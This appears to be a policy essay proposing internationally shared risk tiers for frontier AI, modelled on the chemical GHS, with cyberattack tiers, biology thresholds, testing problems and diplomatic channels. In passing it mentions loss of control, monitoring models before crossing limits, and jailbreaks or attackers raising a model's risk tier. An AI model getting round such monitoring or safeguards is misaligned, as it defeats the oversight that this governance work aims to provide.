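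In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that this depends on how much computation the most dangerous capabilities need. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 may have taken about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods could achieve the same with a third as many. An equally capable new model would then be at the American threshold. After another threefold improvement, it would need about 3 × 10²⁵ operations and exceed only the EU's threshold. These are an outsider's guesses, and Kaplan warns that public estimates of Anthropic's training computation have typically been too high.

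Using models is also getting cheaper. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. That is the cost of running a model, so it doesn't convert directly into training operations, but it affects who can get a dangerous capability out of a model. If hacking followed the same trend, matching the result of AISI's $85 run of Claude Opus 4.6 would cost about $6.50 a year later and 50 cents the year after that.

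OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using pretraining loss instead, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Each company would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomes the idea but thinks loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. An obvious drawback for tiers is that pretraining loss does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Loss figures also aren't comparable if companies measure them on different texts.

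Computation is still worth keeping as a first filter. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, so a regulator can require protection against theft before there is a finished model to test. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the state's thresholds for giving the law a clear, narrow scope, though it says the definition could be better. A high threshold spares thousands of small companies from paying for tests that would almost certainly find nothing.

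The filter should only decide who has to test, and the test results should decide the tier. A regulator also needs a way to cover dangerous models that fall below the filter's threshold, as the European Commission can through designation. This is especially important for specialised biology models, which may need little computation.

Regulators could also apply the filter to companies instead of individual models. Josh You writes in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. If every company that spent more than a certain amount had to test all its new models, the rule would cover the Claude models that fall below 10²⁶. It would miss a small company with an unusually efficient method, so designation would still be necessary.

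### One model, three biology verdicts

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set thresholds for biological weapons. In summary:

| Company | First threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2026) | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and deploy, a known weapon | Significant help with novel weapons |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Meaningful help for novices to create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people |
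| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Help for people with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | None |

The three companies' first thresholds are similar. Each depends on whether a model would help someone build a weapon they could not otherwise build. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test that compares how often novices complete a simulation of the core steps with the model and without it.

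The verdict then depends on which tools the novices without the model are allowed to use. Suppose novices complete the simulated steps 5% of the time with the tools of 2021, 12% with today's search engines and free models, and 15% with Heron, the invented model. Heron's success rate is three times the 2021 rate but only a quarter higher than today's. OpenAI's definition uses the older baseline, so Heron could well reach its High threshold. A company that used today's tools as the baseline might conclude that Heron adds little.

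The definitions also cover different parts of an attack. If Heron helps people make a known agent but not deploy it, it could meet OpenAI's definition without meeting Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's verdict would depend on an estimate of how many people would try and how much harm they would do. Each company might still add safeguards as a precaution, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4. But a customer, an insurer or a foreign regulator comparing the three verdicts would learn as much about the companies' definitions as about Heron.

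The EU's Code of Practice requires each company that signs it to define its own risk tiers, so it does not create a shared set. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the tiers must be measurable and include at least one that none of the company's models has reached. Companies must also leave a safety margin for weak tests and for safeguards that people might get around, and estimate when their models will pass the highest tier reached so far.

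### What the Oxford memo proposes

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative made the most direct attempt at a common standard, bringing together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports what the experts discussed.

The memo bases tiers on expected harm. Where the evidence allows, risk managers would estimate the chance and severity of each harm, as the nuclear and aviation industries do. For example, an 85% chance of a minor harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, but a 95% chance of the minor harm or a 5% chance of the serious one might not be. For dangers that are hard to quantify, risk managers would describe harmful scenarios. The top tier would cover a scenario that happens in full, and lower tiers would cover partial versions. They would use capability tiers only where neither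 method works.

Developers would classify a model several times, starting before training with a forecast based on computation, data and design. Borderline models would go into the higher tier, and the margin that counts as borderline would be wider for more dangerous tiers. After release, even if the model's capabilities stayed the same, it could move up a tier because someone found a new jailbreak or a group of attackers became more skilled.

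Caputo and colleagues think cybersecurity suits numerical estimates best, partly because organisations already report attacks. They also expect minor harms to appear before major ones, because models will break into weak systems before strong ones. That was a reasonable expectation in June 2025, but it gives little time to prepare, since Anthropic had built Mythos Preview within a year.

The memo leaves the hardest choices open, including the number of tiers, their cut-offs and how society should choose them. Caputo and colleagues do insist that governments and the public should decide how much risk is acceptable. They describe two ways to attach safeguards to tiers but do not choose between them. In one, a company picks the cheapest safeguards that bring its model within a risk budget. In the other, a regulator prescribes the safeguards whatever they cost. They also want to weigh a model's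 benefits, but admit that nobody can yet measure these well enough to compare them with the risks.

Expected harm is a poor basis for an international tier because it differs from one country to another. A model that can attack hospital networks is more dangerous where hospitals rarely update their software. Two regulators could therefore correctly put the same model in different tiers. A shared tier would work better if it were based only on what the model can do, leaving each country to estimate the harm and choose its response.

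The memo suggests that evaluators could save work by grouping older models with similar training computation and data, then testing one from each group when a new technique appears. But Domingues and colleagues found that eight open-weight models reacted very differently to the same fine-tuning, so one model's results could easily be misleading about the rest of its group. Grouping would still be a good way to decide which models to test first.

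### A building-block scheme for AI

The GHS lets countries choose which hazard classes to adopt, but they can't change the cut-offs. An AI version could start with one class for cyberattacks and another for biological and chemical weapons, because the American bills and the EU's Code all cover both. Loss of control and large-scale manipulation could be added later as optional classes, so the EU could adopt the manipulation class without persuading anyone else to.

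Each class would have a few tiers with shared cut-offs. For cyberattacks, these might be:

| Tier | What the model can do without human help |
|---|---|
| 1 | Exploit a known flaw in a single machine |
| 2 | Complete at least 15 steps of a 30-step attack on a simulated network |
| 3 | Complete all 30 steps in at least 30% of runs |

The standard would also specify the tools, the computing budget and the number of runs. It would apply to the model with its safeguards off. As in the GHS, a country that adopted one tier would have to adopt every more dangerous tier in the same class. For example, it could leave out Tier 1, but if it adopted Tier 2 it would also have to adopt Tier 3.

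Safeguards would remain a national decision. Three imaginary countries might use the scheme like this:

| Country | Classes adopted | Cyber tiers adopted | What happens to a model in cyber Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cyber, weapons, manipulation | 1, 2 and 3 | Its developer needs a licence before release |
| B | Cyber, weapons | 2 and 3 | Its developer must notify the government and protect the parameters from theft |
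| C | Cyber | 3 | Nobody may publish the parameters |

Heron would be in Tier 3 in all three countries, though its developer would have different duties in each. A weaker model in Tier 1 would have a tier only in Country A. Country B could adopt Country A's licence later without retesting any models.

To agree on tiers, AI regulators would need to share test results, or at least recognise one another's tests, as well as use the same criteria. Chemical authorities that all follow the GHS still disagree about many substances, partly because they use different studies. AI regulators have an advantage over toxicologists because two institutes can easily confirm that they have identical copies of a model. They would also have far fewer models to classify, since the first filter would remove most of them.

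Setting the cut-offs would be the hardest part of the negotiation. A country with a leading AI company has reason to want a high cut-off for Tier 3, while a country that only buys AI has reason to want a low one. Letting each government choose its own safeguards should make agreement easier, because a government could accept a cut-off without committing to restrict anything.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that regulation should start by requiring transparency, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That pace is a good reason not to write safeguards into an international standard, but a weaker reason to reject shared tiers, which would make companies' disclosures easier to compare.

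### Too few tests, leaked tests and secret results

A more serious objection is that AI has few tests that several laboratories have checked against one another. Even a good test can give two institutes different answers by chance. Suppose that Heron's true success rate is exactly 30% and each institute gives it ten runs. Each institute has about a 62% chance of seeing at least three successes, so about 47% of the time one institute would see at least three and the other would see fewer. If the true rate were 60%, this would happen only about 2% of the time.

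The GHS has remained in use despite similar disagreements between repeated rat tests, and an AI scheme probably could too. If two competent institutes disagreed, the higher tier could apply until more runs settled the matter. It would be sensible to set cut-offs first for hacking, where success is easy to recognise, and later for loss of control.

AI tests also become less useful once their questions are published, because developers may train on them, by accident or on purpose, and a test that every model passes no longer separates the tiers. Toxicologists don't have this problem, because publishing a toxicity test doesn't change how rats react to a chemical. The institutes could keep most of the tasks private and replace some of them every year. To keep the cut-off in the same place, they could run the old and new versions on the same set of models and check that the same ones reached Tier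 3. This would cost money, and countries outside the group that held the tasks would have to trust that group.

Secrecy is the objection with the least satisfactory answer. Governments may not want rivals to know how well a model can attack computer networks, especially if their own agencies use it. Companies also keep evidence private. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites. In its later study of AI research at Anthropic, METR explained that much of the evidence the company redacted had several plausible interpretations. Experts in another country, who will never see that evidence, might have interpreted it differently.

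A government can also cut off foreign testers. According to CSIS, the United States issued an export control directive on 12 June 2026 that blocked non-US citizens from accessing Mythos and Fable. If such restrictions became common, other countries would have to accept American test results or classify the models from public information.

Countries could still exchange short notices instead of full results. A notice reading "cyber Tier 3, ten runs, 100 million tokens per run" reveals that a model is dangerous but not how to repeat the attack. Allies could also let one another's institutes repeat a sample of the tests. Rivals would probably exchange only the notice, and a government that doubted it could not check it. This arrangement between rivals would be much weaker than the GHS, under which a sceptical authority can usually look up at least some of the studies behind a classification.

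### Which channels could carry it?

The international network of AI safety institutes is the natural place to develop the tests. Its members include Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan and South Korea, and it has run joint testing exercises. Companies that sign the EU's Code must take the network's officially endorsed guidance into account when they list a model's risks, so a shared set of hazard classes could enter European practice without a new law. But the network cannot bind its members, and China does not belong to it.

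In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It could use the same biology test and cut-off for all five companies' models, which would remove much of the confusion over Heron. Companies could also agree on a shared test and cut-off among themselves. Twenty companies signed safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024, and Pachocki's common limits would need similar cooperation.

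California offers a less obvious route. Its Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definition of a frontier model, with the first report due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department must consider similar thresholds in international standards and federal law, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, so it would have to consider any capability cut-off the network published. New York and Illinois might follow, since their definitions are so similar to California's. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to comply with the strictest common standard, so agreement among a few states could have effects well beyond them.

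China and the United States would need a separate channel. In September 2026 the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. They are unlikely to exchange test results soon, but an official who receives an urgent message through the incident channel will need shared terms to understand how serious it is. The two governments could begin by agreeing on what a "Tier 3 cyber" model is and promising to notify each other if someone steals one or loses control of it. This wouldn't require them to agree on how either country should regulate its own companies.
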